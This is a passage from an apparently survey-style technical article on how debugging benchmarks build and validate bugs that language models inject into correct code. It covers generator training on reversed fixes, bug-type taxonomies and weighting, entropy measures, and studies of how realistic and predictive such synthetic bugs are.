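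The last rule also removes many tiny bugs. The two lines in the diff above differ by one character and are about 97% similar, so this pair would not have entered the training data. Szalontai and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their thresholds by intuition and didn't test others.

The filters left 10,310 pairs. During training, Szalontai and colleagues regularly had the model insert bugs into the correct QuixBugs programs, and they stopped training as soon as the number of programs that still passed their tests rose. The finished model produced ten versions of each of the 3,438 reference programs. They removed duplicates, invalid code, unchanged programs, harmless changes and versions that differed too much from the original, which left 12,629 items, or 37% of all attempts. The median item has three changed lines. Some items only delete or only insert lines, although every training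 example did both, so the model did more than copy the form of its examples.

### Reversing fixes from whole projects

CodeNet's programs are answers to small exercises, whereas Chen and colleagues, in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained their generator on fixes from real software projects. They took more than 134,000 fixes from four existing datasets, reconstructed the file after each fix, and computed the diff that restores the buggy version. They dropped changes that mostly concerned comments, imports or layout, checked that each diff worked in both directions, and excluded every project that appears in SWE-bench Verified. They then selected examples to balance the types of bug and the projects, and inspected them by hand. This left 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 repositories.

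Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on these reversed fixes in a single pass using one graphics card. The model receives a complete, correct source file with numbered lines and writes a diff that introduces a bug. The input doesn't specify the bug's location or type, so the model learns from the reversed fixes to choose both a plausible place and the change itself.

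A second version, SWE-at-Scale+, uses one model to describe a change that introduces a bug and another to write the code. To build the training data, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash describe each reversed fix, including where to make the change, what the code currently does, what to modify and what effect to expect. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write such a description for a correct file. Another model carries out the description, which looks like an ordinary request to modify code, without being told that the result is a bug. Chen and colleagues did this to limit the influence of that model's own habits in making bugs.

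The direct version produced a usable bug for 72.6% of the 500 starting points, SWE-at-Scale+ for 94.0%, and LM Rewrite for 72.2% at best. Chen and colleagues credit the written descriptions for the higher yield of SWE-at-Scale+. The division of labor may also have helped, because another model writes the code in SWE-at-Scale+, while the small model in the direct version has to write a diff that fits the file exactly, and any diff that doesn't fit is lost.

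The direct version used about 17,450 tokens per item, at most half as many as LM Rewrite and less than 1% of FeatAdd's total. Chen and colleagues also used it to attempt 200 bugs in each of 50 files. Nearly half of the attempts were usable, and 88% of the usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% for LM Modify with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a separate test, raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 reduced the usable share from 69% to 23%.

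A generator doesn't have to be stronger than the solvers, as WizardCoder showed with solvers of up to 32 billion parameters. SWE-at-Scale is a clearer case, because each of the four solvers repaired fewer than half of its bugs, although one of them solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified. A trained generator only needs to imitate mistakes that people have made. Some of the failures may come from flawed items, such as bug reports that omit information the solver needs, so a low pass rate alone doesn't prove that the bugs are good.

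Training on human mistakes doesn't remove every link between generator and solver either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the descriptions that SWE-at-Scale+ learned from and was also one of the four solvers. Another solver, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is from the same family as the model Chen and colleagues trained to make the bugs.

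## How bug categories are chosen and balanced

An overall pass rate averages over many kinds of bug, so it depends partly on how many of each kind the benchmark contains. To control the mix, a builder has to choose a list of bug types and decide how many bugs of each to include. Some of the pipelines described so far name a type in every prompt, while others leave the mix to the generator and the tests.

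### Two lists of bug types

Tian and colleagues adapted the list for DebugBench from *Find the Bug*, a 2004 book of incorrect programs by Adam Barr. It has four major categories and 18 minor types:

| Category | Minor types, with number of items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | confusing `=` with `==` (137), unclosed parentheses (133), missing colons (129), unclosed strings (125), illegal comments (124), misplaced commas or semicolons (68), illegal indentation (45) | 761 |
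| Reference | faulty indexing (206), undefined objects (187), undefined methods (167), illegal keywords (124) | 684 |
| Logic | condition errors (260), operation errors (180), variable errors (100), other errors (50) | 590 |
| Multiple | two bugs (750), three bugs (750), four bugs (718) | 2,218 |

The "multiple" category, which covers more than half of the benchmark, groups programs by the number of bugs rather than the type. A four-bug program might contain a missing colon, two undefined objects and a wrong condition. Tian and colleagues explain that they needed many programs with several bugs to have enough for each combination of types. But 15 single-bug types allow 105 different pairs, 455 sets of three and 1,365 sets of four, so the 718 four-bug programs can't include every set of four even once. The benchmark has enough programs only for combinations of the three broad categories.

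Tian and colleagues also compared their list with the 14 classes of fault in QuixBugs and found a counterpart for 11. The three without a counterpart are wrong constants in data structures, missing function calls and missing lines. The last two are omissions, where the solver has to add something instead of correcting what is there.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* takes its categories from Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), a system that IBM developed to monitor software projects. Chillarege's *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* defines a defect as a necessary change and groups defects by the kind of change that fixes them. There should be only a few groups, so that people make fewer sorting mistakes, and the groups should be "orthogonal", meaning that each defect fits only one.

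ODC has eight types, of which the benchmark uses five:

- *Assignment*, such as a default list that a Python function accidentally shares between calls.
- *Checking*, such as an inverted condition or a boundary that is off by one.
- *Algorithm*, such as a wrong formula or a loop that never ends.
- *Build/Package/Merge*, such as calling a method that an object doesn't have.
- *Timing/Serialization*, such as trying to save data in a format that can't hold it.

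The builders dropped two types that a small code edit can't produce: Function, which requires a design change, and Documentation. They also dropped Interface as a separate type and moved errors in using external libraries to Build/Package/Merge.

The five types contain 23 sub-types, which overlap despite the system's name. "Variable shadowing", where a variable hides another of the same name, appears under both Assignment and Checking. So does reusing the name of a built-in Python function, with slightly different wording. In the binary search example, changing `low = middle + 1` to `low = middle` could count as an off-by-one error under Checking, or as a wrong formula or an infinite loop under Algorithm. In DebugBench it would probably be an operation error, the type that Tian and colleagues match with QuixBugs' missing "+1".

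The choice of categories also determines which bugs a benchmark leaves out. Syntax errors make up 37% of DebugBench's single-bug items, but *Precise Debugging Benchmark* has no category for them. It does include "name error", a variable used before it has a value, even though its injection prompt excludes a nearly identical mistake for being too easy.

The builders used their list of 23 bug sub-types to compare language models with mutation testing. The default rules of two mutation tools, PIT and mutmut, can produce only 10 of the sub-types, mostly in Checking and the arithmetic part of Algorithm. The other 13 include invalid method calls and changing a list while looping over it. However, the comparison covers what each method could produce, so it doesn't show how often the language models actually produced those 13. The builders also wrote the list themselves, and a programmer could add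 more rules to a mutation tool.

### How the mix changes the score

If a benchmark has K categories, its overall score is a weighted average of the pass rates in each:

overall score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ is the solver's pass rate in the first category and w₁ is that category's weight. The weights add up to 1. If every item counts equally, a category's weight is its share of the items.

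DebugBench shows how much the category weights can matter. We calculated the category rates and averages below from the pass rates and item counts that Tian and colleagues published for the 18 minor types. DeepSeek refers to the open model DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct.

| | Items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 761 | 88.2% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| Reference | 684 | 79.9% | 69.5% | 60.1% |
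| Logic | 590 | 70.0% | 54.9% | 39.7% |
| Multiple | 2,218 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| **Average, categories equal** | | 75.0% | 62.0% | 55.6% |
| **Average, items equal** | | 70.6% | 57.0% | 54.2% |

Tian and colleagues report pass rates of 75.0% for GPT-4 and 62.1% for GPT-3.5. Their formula averages over items, but these figures match the plain average of the four bug categories, apart from a small difference that could be rounding. Counting every item equally lowers GPT-4's score to 70.6%, because programs with several bugs make up 52% of the items but only 25% of the weight in the plain average. Averaging over the 18 minor bug types instead would give 77.8%.

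Changing the mix of categories can also change how two models rank, but only if each is better than the other in at least one category. GPT-4 has the highest repair rate of the six models in all four categories, so no weighting of the four could change its first place. Among the 18 minor types, it comes second only on unclosed strings, where DeepSeek repaired 94.4% and GPT-4 91.4%. The category weights therefore can't explain why GPT-4, which wrote the bugs, also came first, but the particular bugs it wrote within each category might.

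The order of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek is less secure. GPT-3.5 leads by 6.5 points when the categories count equally and by less than 3 when the items do. If programs with several bugs made up more than about three quarters of the benchmark, with the other categories in their present proportions, DeepSeek would lead. On programs with four bugs it is already well ahead, at 49.2% against 38.7%. (DeepSeek's results are odd in one respect, since it repaired more of the programs with three bugs than of those with two.)

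The same issue affects scores other than the pass rate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* also measures bug recall, the share of injected bugs that a solver fixes, and compares five models' recall by category. Four of them did best on Build/Package/Merge bugs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on all types. Adding more Build/Package/Merge bugs would therefore raise the other four models' overall recall more than Gemini's.

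### What generators produce without guidance

According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a generator that isn't given a list of bug types can converge on a single family, typically Checking. Partly for this reason, the benchmark's builders draw a category at random and put it in the prompt.

Sonwane and colleagues compared the mix of bugs in several collections, using ten categories. They found that SWE-smith, the collection of Yang and colleagues, contains unusually many logic and conditional bugs. They attribute this to SWE-smith's methods, which include fixed rules and mostly change a small piece of code. In their own baseline, BugInstruct, an agent deliberately inserts a subtle bug. Most of these bugs instead involved stale or shared data, or a function that accidentally changes its caller's data.

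The BugInstruct result probably reflects the prompt more than the model's own tendencies. All five bugs suggested in the prompt involve shared data or data that changes unexpectedly. Examples meant as inspiration can thus narrow the mix of bugs as much as giving no examples.

FeatAdd, which collects bugs from attempts to add a feature, had the most even mix of bug categories. Sonwane and colleagues also found it similar to SWE-bench and to R2E-Gym, a collection made by undoing past changes in Python projects. They present both findings as strengths, but evenness alone does not show that a collection is realistic. If programmers made one kind of mistake far more often than others, a realistic collection would be uneven.

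Chen and colleagues put a number on variety, using *entropy*. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each type among a generator's usable bugs, the entropy H in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

Suppose a generator makes eight usable bugs in the binary search program:

| Number of bugs of each type | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 8 of one type | 0 bits |
| 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 1.75 bits |
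| 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 bits |

Entropy rises with the number of bug types and with how evenly the bugs are spread among them. Chen and colleagues calculated it for each of 50 files and averaged the results. A generator that made only one type of bug per file would score zero, even if the type differed from file to file.

After 200 attempts per file, the bug types produced by SWE-at-Scale, a generator trained on reversed fixes, had an entropy of 2.06 bits, equivalent to about 4.2 equally common types per file. LM Modify, which prompts a model without that training for a bug, reached 1.22 bits, or about 2.3 types. Both produced a similar number of usable bugs, about 95 and 88 per file, so that number can't explain the gap.

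Sample size complicates some of the other results. SWE-at-Scale's entropy was only 0.58 bits after five attempts per file and rose later. Part of the rise, which Chen and colleagues interpret as growing diversity, comes from sampling more bugs from the same mix. If about half of the attempts are usable, five attempts leave two or three bugs, and three bugs have an entropy of at most 1.58 bits, even if all are of different types.

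The temperature test has the same problem. With ten attempts per file, entropy rose from 0.53 bits at temperature 0 to 1.17 at 0.6, then fell to 0.71 at temperature 1, where each file had only about 2.3 usable bugs on average, too few to show much variety. A fairer comparison would use the same number of usable bugs at each temperature.

The training data also affected the mix. Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model on 2,000 examples each, drawn from 5 to 100 projects. Entropy increased with the number of projects, so the improvement didn't depend on having more examples.

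Entropy values are comparable only between collections that use the same list of types, because splitting one type into two can raise the entropy even if the bugs stay the same. Entropy also doesn't depend on which types are present, so eight bugs spread evenly over four types would score 2 bits even if programmers never encountered those types.

### How filters change a balanced request

Asking for equal numbers of each type doesn't guarantee equal numbers in the benchmark, since some types pass the validation filter more often than others. If r is the share of requests for a type and s is the share of its bugs that survive, then:

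final share of type c = r_c s_c / (r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + r_K s_K)

For example, a builder might request 100 Checking bugs and 100 Timing bugs, and keep only those that cause a test to fail. If 80 of the Checking bugs do so but only 20 of the Timing bugs do, the benchmark will be 80% Checking bugs.

Differences of this kind are likely because tests detect some types more easily. A missing colon prevents a Python program from running, so every test fails. A call that blocks other tasks may only slow the program down, so tests that check only its answers will still pass. Time limits can have the opposite effect. SWE-smith's two-minute limit removes most infinite loops, which *Precise Debugging Benchmark* treats as a separate sub-type.

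*Precise Debugging Benchmark* chooses at random which of its five bug types to request, but the test check and later steps can change the proportions. When the builders removed the items that most solvers had repaired perfectly, they probably removed a larger share of Build/Package/Merge bugs than of other types, because most models found those easiest to fix.

A benchmark builder can balance the bug types by generating bugs until each type reaches a quota, but some types are possible only in certain programs. Serialization bugs require code that saves or sends data, and illegal indentation requires a language where indentation matters. Python is the only such language in DebugBench, which may be why illegal indentation is its smallest bug type, with 45 items.

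Quotas can equalize the number of bugs of each type but still leave the types in different kinds of programs. If serialization bugs appear mainly in long programs, a low pass rate on them might be due to program length rather than the bug type. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that models repaired fewer programs as length increased. To separate the two effects, a benchmark builder could insert several types of bug into the same reference programs and compare the pass rates.

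### Equal shares or real frequencies

The best mix depends on the purpose of the benchmark. A benchmark meant to show which bugs a solver struggles with needs enough items of every type, so roughly equal shares are sensible. DebugBench has 50 items in its "other" logic type, so GPT-4's pass rate of 72.2% on them has a standard error of about six points. Dividing all 4,253 items equally among the 18 types would give 236 of each and reduce the standard error to about three points.

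A benchmark meant to predict how often a solver will succeed in everyday work should weight each bug type by how often programmers face it. If the builder publishes the pass rate for each type, users can apply weights that suit their own purpose. For a team whose bugs are 10% syntax, 30% reference and 60% logic errors, GPT-4's pass rates on DebugBench give a weighted score of 74.8%. This assumes that the team's logic errors are about as hard as those GPT-4 inserted into LeetCode solutions, which may not be true for a large project.

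The real frequencies are also hard to know, partly because they depend on when someone counts. Chillarege measures a product's maturity by how its mix of defects changes during a project, so no single mix describes the whole project. He also notes that code inspection, where people read the code without running it, can find 40% to 60% of all defects. A benchmark based on failing tests or users' bug reports would miss many of those. It would also contain few missing colons, because programmers usually fix them before anyone else sees the code.

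Fixes from public projects give some evidence of which bugs programmers encounter. Chen and colleagues tried to balance the bug types in their training data, but logic and interface bugs were still the most common, which they attribute to how often these occur in real fixes. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* dropped interface bugs as a separate category. The benchmark's mix may work well for comparing bug types, but it would poorly estimate how often programmers encounter each one.

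The frequencies also depend on who writes the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions that people wrote in Python, Java and C with versions that language models wrote from the same descriptions. The researchers used automatic code checkers to find problems, then sorted them by ODC type. The human code had more of the problems typical of mature projects, while the models' code had more problems that were simple and repetitive, such as unused parameters.

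These results are warnings about code quality, and many would never make a test fail, so a builder can't use them directly as weights for a debugging benchmark. But they suggest that a mix based on older human code will become less representative as models write more of the code that programmers have to debug. Improta and colleagues also found that the profiles differed between programming languages, which is a problem for benchmarks that apply one set of weights to all languages.

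### Labels that models assign

Any claim about the mix of bugs depends on correct labels, which often come from a language model. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, the generator labels the sub-type of each bug it has just inserted. Sonwane and colleagues used a model to create their ten categories, by repeatedly summarizing bugs from all the collections, and to assign each bug to one of them. Chen and colleagues followed this approach to label the training data.

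Some of the examples in Sonwane and colleagues' paper look mislabeled. The Pygments test that failed because a color contrast had improved appears under "copy semantics, mutability aliasing, or in-place mutation of inputs". Another bug, in which a web address resolves incorrectly, appears under resource handling. The bug descriptions don't justify these labels, but the model also saw the code changes, which may justify them.

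People also misclassify defects, often confusing Algorithm with Checking or Assignment, and Chillarege lists human error and confusion among the pitfalls of classification. A model can add a more systematic error if it puts most unclear cases in the same category. That category will then look common in every collection, including the human ones, and the collections will seem more alike than they are.

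Random labeling errors make a collection look more varied than it is. If a generator makes eight Checking bugs and the labeler puts one in each of two other categories, the measured entropy is 1.06 bits instead of zero. Such errors could account for some of SWE-at-Scale's lead over LM Modify if SWE-at-Scale's bugs are harder to classify. Those bugs change about 19 lines on average, enough for one bug to fit several types.

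## How realistic the bugs are

Benchmark builders call their bugs realistic in three senses. A bug is *plausible* if an experienced programmer could believe that a person made it. A collection of bugs is *representative* if it contains the same kinds of bugs as ordinary programming, in similar proportions, and *predictive* if solvers' results on it match their results on naturally occurring bugs.

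A collection of bugs can have one of these properties without the others. A thousand copies of the `<=` bug in binary search would all be plausible, but the collection would not be representative. A collection of odd-looking bugs might still be predictive if it ranks solvers correctly. Someone choosing a model for debugging mainly needs a predictive benchmark, but benchmark builders have mostly tested plausibility, which is easier to test.

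### Plausible bugs

Tian and colleagues paired QuixBugs programs with DebugBench items of the same bug type and programming language, and used two language models as judges. Each judge received both programs with an explanation of each bug, and chose the bug more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug in 57.1% of 420 comparisons and the QuixBugs bug in 42.6%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet also favored DebugBench, by 53.1% to 46.9%.

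A judge with no preference would usually score within five percentage points of 50% in 420 comparisons. Claude's result is inside that range (p ≈ 0.2) and GPT-4's is outside it (p ≈ 0.003). However, this calculation wrongly treats the comparisons as independent. Each QuixBugs program was compared with five DebugBench items in both orders, so the 420 comparisons probably consist of 42 programs used ten times each. If a QuixBugs bug looks odd, the judge could choose the DebugBench item all ten times. A correlation of only about 0.15 between answers for the same program would be enough for chance to explain GPT-4's result too.

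GPT-4 had also written the DebugBench bugs and their explanations, so it was judging its own output. Claude's result is better evidence, and it shows no clear preference.

The comparison covered only the 7 of DebugBench's 18 bug types that have a counterpart in QuixBugs. These types account for 1,237 of DebugBench's 4,253 items and exclude missing colons, unclosed strings and all the programs with several bugs. QuixBugs is also a weak standard of realism, since people deliberately wrote its bugs as challenges. Tian and colleagues conclude that the comparison substantially reduces concerns about realism, but they still list synthetic bugs among the limitations of their study.

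*Precise Debugging Benchmark* mixed 100 of its own items with 100 from DebugBench, matched by number of bugs and problem domain. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience judged whether each bug had occurred naturally or a language model had injected it. They saw the task description and the buggy program, but not where it came from. Their accuracy was 55.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.1% to 61.7%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The paper therefore reports no evidence that experts can reliably distinguish its bugs from natural ones.

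The study can't support that conclusion, because the supposedly natural bugs came from DebugBench, where GPT-4 had injected them. The same appendix describes DebugBench as synthetic. The experts were comparing bugs from newer models with bugs from an older one, so the correct answer was "injected" in all 200 cases.

It would still be useful to know how many items from each source the experts labeled "injected". With 100 items from each, 55% accuracy means that they gave this label to ten more of the new items than of the DebugBench items. If they gave it to 15 new items and 5 from DebugBench, they mistook nearly every injected bug for a natural one. That would be strong evidence that the bugs are plausible. But the accuracy would also be 55% if the counts were 95 and 85, and in that case the experts recognized nearly all of the injected bugs.

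Chen and colleagues compared synthetic bugs with real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers saw one of each in the same code context, each with its code change and bug report, and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in real development. The majority vote decided each comparison. The synthetic bug won 55.9% of comparisons for SWE-at-Scale and 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. It won at most 51.8% for LM Rewrite, in which a model reimplements a function, and far fewer for LM Modify, in which a model is asked directly for a bug.

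If synthetic and real bugs had the same properties, engineers would be equally likely to judge either one more typical, and the synthetic bugs would score 50%. A score above 50% means that the engineers found the synthetic bugs more typical than the real ones, so a higher score is not always better.

Suppose that 60% of real bugs are of common kinds and 40% are odd, and that engineers always judge a common bug more realistic than an odd one but choose at random between two of the same kind. If a generator made only common bugs, engineers would prefer its bugs in 70% of comparisons with real ones: all of those against odd bugs and half of the rest. Each generated bug would be plausible, but the collection would lack the odd kinds that make up 40% of real bugs. A score of 50% wouldn't prove that the generated bugs match real ones either, since a generator could make some bugs too typical and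 others too strange.

By this standard, LM Rewrite came closest to real bugs, but the differences may not be reliable because the paper doesn't give the number of pairs. It would take at least about 280 independent pairs to clearly distinguish a score of 55.9% from 50%, and about 80 for a score of 61.2%. The engineers may also have judged how the bug reports were written, because a model wrote the reports for the synthetic bugs and people wrote the real ones.

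### Giveaway clues and syntax errors

Some injected bugs are labelled as bugs in the code. Szalontai and colleagues found a DebugBench program with the line `unclosedString = "bug introduction` and another with the comment `// Here is the bug`. The prompt had forbidden comments about the bug, and a filter was meant to catch them, but this one remained. A third program has the word "bug" in angle brackets in the middle of an expression. Tian and colleagues had told GPT-4 to mark the beginning and end of its code with this tag, so the model probably put a tag in the wrong place.

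Other clues are less obvious. In a C++ example from Tian and colleagues, the original code sets a variable to an empty string. To create an unclosed string, GPT-4 added the words "Start of sub-string" and left off the closing quotation mark. A programmer might forget the quotation mark but would have no reason to add those words.

Clues like these can raise pass rates, because a solver can look for the strange name or text instead of working out what the program should do. Szalontai and colleagues don't say how common such clues are. In the hand inspection of DebugBench, about 7% of the items either were unlike real bugs or contained an obvious clue.

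Szalontai and colleagues also found that Python can't parse 832 of DebugBench's 1,414 Python programs (59%), so those programs fail before any code runs. The same is true of 312 of 716 Python programs in one part of CodeEditorBench, which used a similar method, and 193 of 356 in another.

DebugBench's high share of unparsable programs results almost entirely from its design. Syntax errors make up 37% of the single-bug items, and one syntax error is enough to make a program with several bugs unparsable. If the multiple-bug items contained the bug types in the same proportions, and a third of the items in each group were in Python, about 800 Python programs would be unparsable.

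A missing colon is a plausible mistake, but programmers usually fix such errors right away because Python and many code editors report them. A collection in which most programs contain a syntax error is therefore not representative of debugging work. In MegaBugFix, which excludes programs that can't be parsed, the most common symptom is a wrong answer.

### Similar code and similar behavior

A set of inserted bugs can resemble real bugs in one respect and not in another. For example, the FeatAdd bugs of Sonwane and colleagues resemble those in SWE-bench in type but involve much larger changes. The bugs from SWE-at-Scale change 18.8 lines on average, compared with 14.3 in SWE-bench Verified. Chen and colleagues present the larger changes as a sign of complexity, but a representative set would have the same average as SWE-bench Verified.

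SWE-bench Verified is also a narrow standard. Its tasks come from only 12 Python projects, and all of them began as reported issues.

Two bugs can look alike in the code and behave differently, or the reverse. Mutation testing researchers therefore compare which tests each bug causes to fail. A common measure is the *Ochiai coefficient*:

Ochiai = (number of tests that fail for both bugs) / √(number that fail for bug A × number that fail for bug B)

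The coefficient is 1 if the same tests fail for both bugs and 0 if no test fails for both. Suppose the tests for the binary search look for 5, 6, 8 and 9 in the list 2, 5, 8. With the familiar `<=` bug, the searches for 6 and 9 fail. If `high` also starts at `len(values) - 1`, only the search for 6 fails. One test fails for both versions, so the coefficient is 1/√(2 × 1), or about 0.71.

*A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) used this and other measures to compare real Java bugs with mutants from six language models, including GPT-4o, and from older rule-based tools. The language models' mutants were more diverse and behaved more like real bugs than the rule-based tools' mutants. But more of them failed to compile, duplicated another mutant or had no effect. These faults matter less for a debugging benchmark, because its filters can remove most of the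 bad versions, so the builder mainly has to make more attempts.

The study belongs to an older debate about whether mutants can stand in for real faults. As *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* explains, the method assumes that tests written to reveal artificial faults also reveal the real faults *coupled* with them. Researchers have checked this assumption in several ways:

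- Andrews and colleagues concluded in 2005 that tests detected mutants about as easily as real faults. Faults that people had planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones.
- Just and colleagues, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), studied 357 real faults from five Java projects. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even when they covered the same amount of code. Common kinds of mutants were coupled to 73% of the real faults.
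- Ojdanic and colleagues, in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* (2023), found that a mutant's resemblance to a real fault in the code says little about its behavior. PIT, which applies simple rules, produced a behavioral match for about 65% of the real faults in Defects4J. DeepMutation, a neural network trained on real fixes, did so for only about 10%.

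The DeepMutation result shows that a generator trained on human mistakes can learn what bugs look like without learning how they behave. Builders who train generators this way may face the same problem, although DeepMutation's network was far weaker than today's language models.

Even a favorable answer in this debate would not show that inserted bugs are realistic enough for debugging benchmarks, because coupling is about whether tests detect a bug, not what it takes to fix it. A programmer who completely misunderstood binary search might write a function that fails the same tests as the `<=` version. The two bugs would have an Ochiai coefficient of 1, but fixing the `<=` bug means deleting one character, while fixing the other might mean rewriting the function.

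### Predicting results on real bugs

Even among collections of real bugs, results on one don't predict results on another well. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) covers 11 repair tools and 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks. Together, the tools produced patches that passed the tests for 47% of the bugs in Defects4J, but for only 10% to 30% of those in the other four. Someone building a benchmark of synthetic bugs therefore can't expect it to match every set of real ones.

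Artificial bugs can help to reveal this problem. Ouyang, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Automated Program Repair*, tested nine learning-based and three traditional repair tools on Defects4J and on 1,700 artificial bugs that a mutation tool made from its 17 projects. Tools based on large language models fixed the most bugs and were less prone to overfitting the older version of Defects4J, that is, to doing well on it but worse on other bugs.

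For bugs that language models inject, the most direct evidence comes from running the same solvers on synthetic and real collections. Sonwane and colleagues published such results for three models, all using the same agent program:

| Collection | How the bugs arose | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues | 66.9% | 29.3% | 65.7% |
| R2E-Gym | Undoing human changes | 63.5% | 32.8% | 68.7% |
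| SWE-smith | Mostly injected | 65.9% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| BugInstruct | An agent told to insert a bug | 54.6% | 13.4% | 67.8% |
| FeatAdd | An agent adding a feature | 41.4% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Scores on R2E-Gym, whose bugs come from human changes, predicted the SWE-bench Verified scores best, with an average error of about 3 points. SWE-smith's bug types were skewed toward logic errors, but its scores were off by only about 4 points on average, nearly all of it from GPT-5. FeatAdd's bug types resembled SWE-bench's, yet its scores were off by 16 points on average, so a realistic mix of bug types evidently doesn't guarantee realistic scores. Claude Sonnet 4 made the bugs in BugInstruct and FeatAdd, so its scores on them need extra caution, but FeatAdd was also off by more than 10 points for the other two models.

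GPT-4o scores far below the other two models on all five collections. Those two are almost level on SWE-bench Verified but 12 points apart on SWE-smith and FeatAdd.

The ranking of the four solvers that Chen and colleagues tested depended partly on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next led with 97.0%, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash (94.0%), DeepSeek-V4-Flash (91.8%) and GPT-5.4-mini (69.6%). GPT-5.4-mini also came last on every synthetic set. But on an LM Modify set with bugs from Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first with 78%, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 52%.

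SWE-at-Scale+ ranked the solvers in exactly the same order as SWE-bench Verified. That could easily be luck, since the top three scores were only about two points apart and there are only six ways to order three solvers. On present evidence, synthetic bugs can separate a weak solver from strong ones but are unreliable for ranking strong solvers.

Differences in program length, subject and bug reports complicate all these comparisons. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by putting human and injected bugs in the same contest programs. The researchers started with 3,043 programs that contained human bugs and 1,361 corrected versions, then had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each add one bug to every program.

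So far, Granger and colleagues have only run a trial on 135 difficult programs, divided equally among those with human bugs, injected bugs and both. Repairs succeeded least often on programs with both, and never on those in C++. They suggest that human and injected bugs interact. But the mixed programs contain at least two bugs, which makes them harder to repair whoever made them. A fair comparison would need programs with two human bugs or two injected ones. The automatic check also covers only syntax and compilation, so some of the injected changes may be harmless.

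*Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a transfer test of three solvers on 40 DebugBench items, under a heading about real-world debugging. Pass rates ranged from 85% to 90%, a difference of two programs. GPT-5.1-Codex made the most unnecessary edits, as it had on the benchmark's own bugs. This shows that its tendency to make unnecessary edits isn't limited to one collection of injected bugs, but DebugBench's bugs are also injected, so the test can't show whether the tendency extends to natural ones.

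### Gains from training on synthetic bugs

As indirect evidence of realism, some benchmark builders train a model to repair their synthetic bugs and then test it on another benchmark. If the model improves, they argue, the synthetic bugs must resemble real ones.

Szalontai and colleagues did this with four small models, each with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They left out the MegaBugFix programs that came from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, because one of their test benchmarks, HumanEvalFix, uses the same exercises. All four models improved considerably on HumanEvalFix and on the Python repair tasks of MdEval, a debugging benchmark in 20 languages. Szalontai and colleagues conclude that their bugs are realistic.

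A small model may instead have learned only what a repair task requires, such as returning the whole program and leaving correct lines alone, which almost any collection of bugs could teach. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to train the same models on the same programs with a different kind of bug, such as random mutations. HumanEvalFix is also a doubtful stand-in for real bugs, because people inserted its bugs deliberately.

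Sonwane and colleagues made this kind of comparison. They first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 successful repairs of bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. They then trained copies of it on 1,200 more repairs from one source each, and tested them three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Additional training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
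| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

FeatAdd helped most, and Sonwane and colleagues take this as a sign that its bugs are closer to human ones. But the differences are small. About a quarter of the tasks were solved in some of the three runs but not in others, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about one point. FeatAdd's gain of 2.1 points over no additional training is therefore borderline significant, and its lead of 1.2 points over R2E-Gym could be chance. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on FeatAdd lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on FeatAdd raised it to 42.2%.

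The first round of training had also included R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, so the model may have had little left to learn from more repairs from those sources. Novelty can't fully explain the result, since BugInstruct was also new and didn't help. FeatAdd's large changes might also give a model useful practice in searching unfamiliar code, whether or not the bugs resemble human ones.

Even a large and reliable gain would show only that the bugs are useful for training. Practicing scales makes musicians better at playing pieces, but a scale test would be a poor way to rank them as performers. To find out whether a benchmark predicts performance on real bugs, researchers have to compare solvers' scores on both, as in the previous section.

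### Why harder bugs are not more realistic

Benchmark builders often report low pass rates alongside claims that their bugs are realistic. Szalontai and colleagues suggest that solvers did worse on MegaBugFix partly because its generator had learned from complex real-world bugs. Chen and colleagues emphasize that SWE-at-Scale+ is nearly as hard as DeepSWE. But experts wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks specifically for a benchmark of long and demanding work, so similar difficulty doesn't show that the bugs in SWE-at-Scale+ are typical of everyday programming.

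A lower score on synthetic bugs is not by itself evidence that the bugs are realistic. If anything, the results on real issues suggest the opposite. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved 97% of the real issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 37% of SWE-at-Scale+. Its 65% on the LM Modify set was closer to the score on real issues, although engineers had found LM Modify's bugs much less realistic. The 97% probably overstates how well solvers handle new issues, because some of SWE-bench Verified's solutions may have been in their training data.

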